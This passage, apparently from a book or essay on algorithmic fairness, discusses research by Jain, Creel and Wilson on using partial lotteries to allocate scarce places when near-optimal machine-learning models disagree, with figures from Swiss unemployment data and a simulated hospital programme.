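Someone rejected in a random draw can object that they would have been accepted in another draw. People can often make the same objection without a deliberate lottery, because the choice among models that perform almost equally well can be just as arbitrary. In the criminal records and credit data described earlier, switching between such models changed the predictions for over a tenth of people.

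Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, measured this using Swiss unemployment records and a hypothetical job-support scheme. The scheme had places for a quarter of the people and was intended for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 versions of each kind of model on random halves of the training data. The middle columns show how many people only some versions would select, and how many of the places were in dispute.

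| Kind of model | People whose outcome depends on the version | Places in dispute | Correct choices when the top scores win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.8% | 14.0% | 63.1% |
| Random forest | 15.0% | 32.2% | 64.3% |
| Decision tree | 39.0% | 73.7% | 62.9% |

The three kinds of model choose about equally well, but outcomes depend on the version almost six times as often with decision trees as with logistic regression. Training each version on only half of the data probably exaggerates the disagreement between versions somewhat.

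A lottery can replace this hidden chance with a deliberate one. Jain and colleagues gave places to everyone whom all 11 versions selected, then filled the remaining places by lottery among people whom only some versions selected, with better odds for those selected by more versions. The share of correct choices fell by 0.2 percentage points for the first two kinds of model and by 1.4 points for decision trees.

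Human decisions vary too, and judges sometimes disagree even with their own earlier rulings. But Jain and colleagues reject this variation as a substitute for a lottery, because social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalized groups.

### When every employer uses the same model

Rejection by one employer matters less if another might hire the applicant. If all employers use the same model, they all reject the same people. Jain and colleagues note that over 60% of the hundred largest American companies use the same vendor, HireVue, for automated hiring tools.

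Suppose the same people apply to five employers, and each employer accepts 25% of them. If all five use the same ranking, 75% of the applicants get no offer. If each employer held an independent lottery with equal odds, only $0.75^5$, or 24%, would get none. The number of offers is the same in both cases, but under the shared ranking a quarter of the applicants receive all of them.

Equal odds would ignore qualifications, so Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, for example, the 125 highest scorers get places, and the next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the other 125. In the Swiss data, a partial lottery lowered the share of correct choices by 0.8%, from an average of about 63%. Choosing entirely at random would have been right 44% of the time. In simulations with normally distributed scores and more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery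 that reduced expected quality by 2% cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

Their moral argument comes from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to a good even if someone else's claim is slightly stronger. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it. A lottery with odds proportional to their claims respects both. But a lottery between patients with 99% and 1% chances of survival seems very unfair, so the partial lottery leaves out the strongest and weakest claims. They reject lotteries in criminal justice, where the question is what each defendant did, not who has the strongest claim.

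A lottery near the cutoff also helps to test the proxy. A decision-maker who always accepts the top scorers never learns how people just below the cutoff would have done. Accepting some of those people at random provides that information.

### How much choice remains when places are few

Another way to spread rejections is for each decision-maker to draw a different model from the near-optimal set, as the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have suggested. Jain and colleagues test this idea in *Allocation Multiplicity*. The title refers to the many different groups of people whom a decision-maker could select with equally good results. If $n'$ of $n$ applicants are qualified, and $k'$ of the $k$ people selected are qualified, the number of such groups is

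$$\binom{n'}{k'}\binom{n-n'}{k-k'}.$$

With ten applicants, six of them qualified, there are 60 ways to fill five places with four qualified people and one unqualified person. With 100 applicants, the number can exceed $10^{19}$.

Near-optimal models produce very little of this variety. The 2025 study simulated a hospital programme that had places for only some of 1,000 patients, where patients qualified if they would have a certain number of chronic illnesses the following year. Two near-optimal models gave a patient the same outcome about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for two equally good selections drawn at random from all the possible ones.

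In one case, 32% of patients qualified but there were places for only 25%. Any one model left out roughly 32% of the qualified patients. Depending on how the researchers varied the models, between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any model. With the method that varied the models least, almost every qualified patient left out by one model was left out by all of them. All the models also gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, so choosing one of them at random cannot correct that bias.

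However, the 75% figure measures how much variety is possible in hindsight, across all equally good selections. No lottery could achieve it with the information available at the time. Identifying those selections requires knowing who will turn out to be qualified, and someone who knew that could select only qualified people.

### Publishing the odds and drawing once

A decision-maker can announce a lottery and publish its odds, which is harder to do for arbitrary outcomes that depend on how a model happened to be trained. Publishing the odds does not weaken the deterrent against gaming, because the theory already assumes that applicants know them. It also makes the lottery harder to drop once the honest scores are in.

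But published odds mean little if someone can repeat the draw. An official who secretly draws up to ten times among three equally likely candidates has a 98% chance of getting a favourite selected. Redrawing a language model's response until its score looks good creates the same problem. The institution can prevent this by fixing the candidates and their odds beforehand, then holding a single public draw with a source of randomness that nobody involved controls.

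Applicants can also retry. In Braverman and Garg's first example, an unqualified applicant gets in half the time, so one who can apply five times with independent draws has a 97% chance of getting in at least once. Allowing one draw per applicant in each round limits this, but institutions that hold separate lotteries would have to coordinate to enforce that limit. Such coordination conflicts with the case for independent lotteries, which are meant to give people more than one chance.

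### Drawing people or drawing models

*Allocation Multiplicity* also compares varying the model with a lottery over people. The lottery gave three quarters of the places to the highest scorers and assigned the rest at random among the patients ranked just below. The table compares this lottery with the method that usually varied outcomes most, which was building linear scoring rules from different sets of features. Lower agreement means more outcomes change from one draw to the next.

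| Places | Qualified patients | Agreement between two models | Agreement between two lotteries | Qualified among those chosen by the models | Qualified among those chosen by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 95% | 94% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| 25% | 55% | 92% | 94% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 32% | 95% | 89% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| 50% | 55% | 94% | 89% | 90.2% | 88.5% |

The lottery varied outcomes more in three of the four cases, while losing at most 1.7 percentage points. The larger practical difference is that a decision-maker can widen a lottery at will, whereas the disagreement among models depends on how they were trained.

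The risk of gaming is some reason to choose a model at random rather than hold a lottery based on one published score. Such a lottery deters gaming only by reducing the benefit of a high score. Choosing a model at random can also make gaming harder, if people need a different trick to pass each model.

Drawing one of 11 models gives each person a chance of selection equal to the share of models that select them, and a lottery weighted by those shares can give roughly the same chance. The two methods differ in whether people are rejected as a group. Suppose one model in ten relies on a shortcut that rejects everyone from a certain district, and the other nine accept all 200 qualified applicants who live there. Drawing a model rejects all 200 one time in ten and none otherwise, while a weighted lottery rejects about 20 every time.
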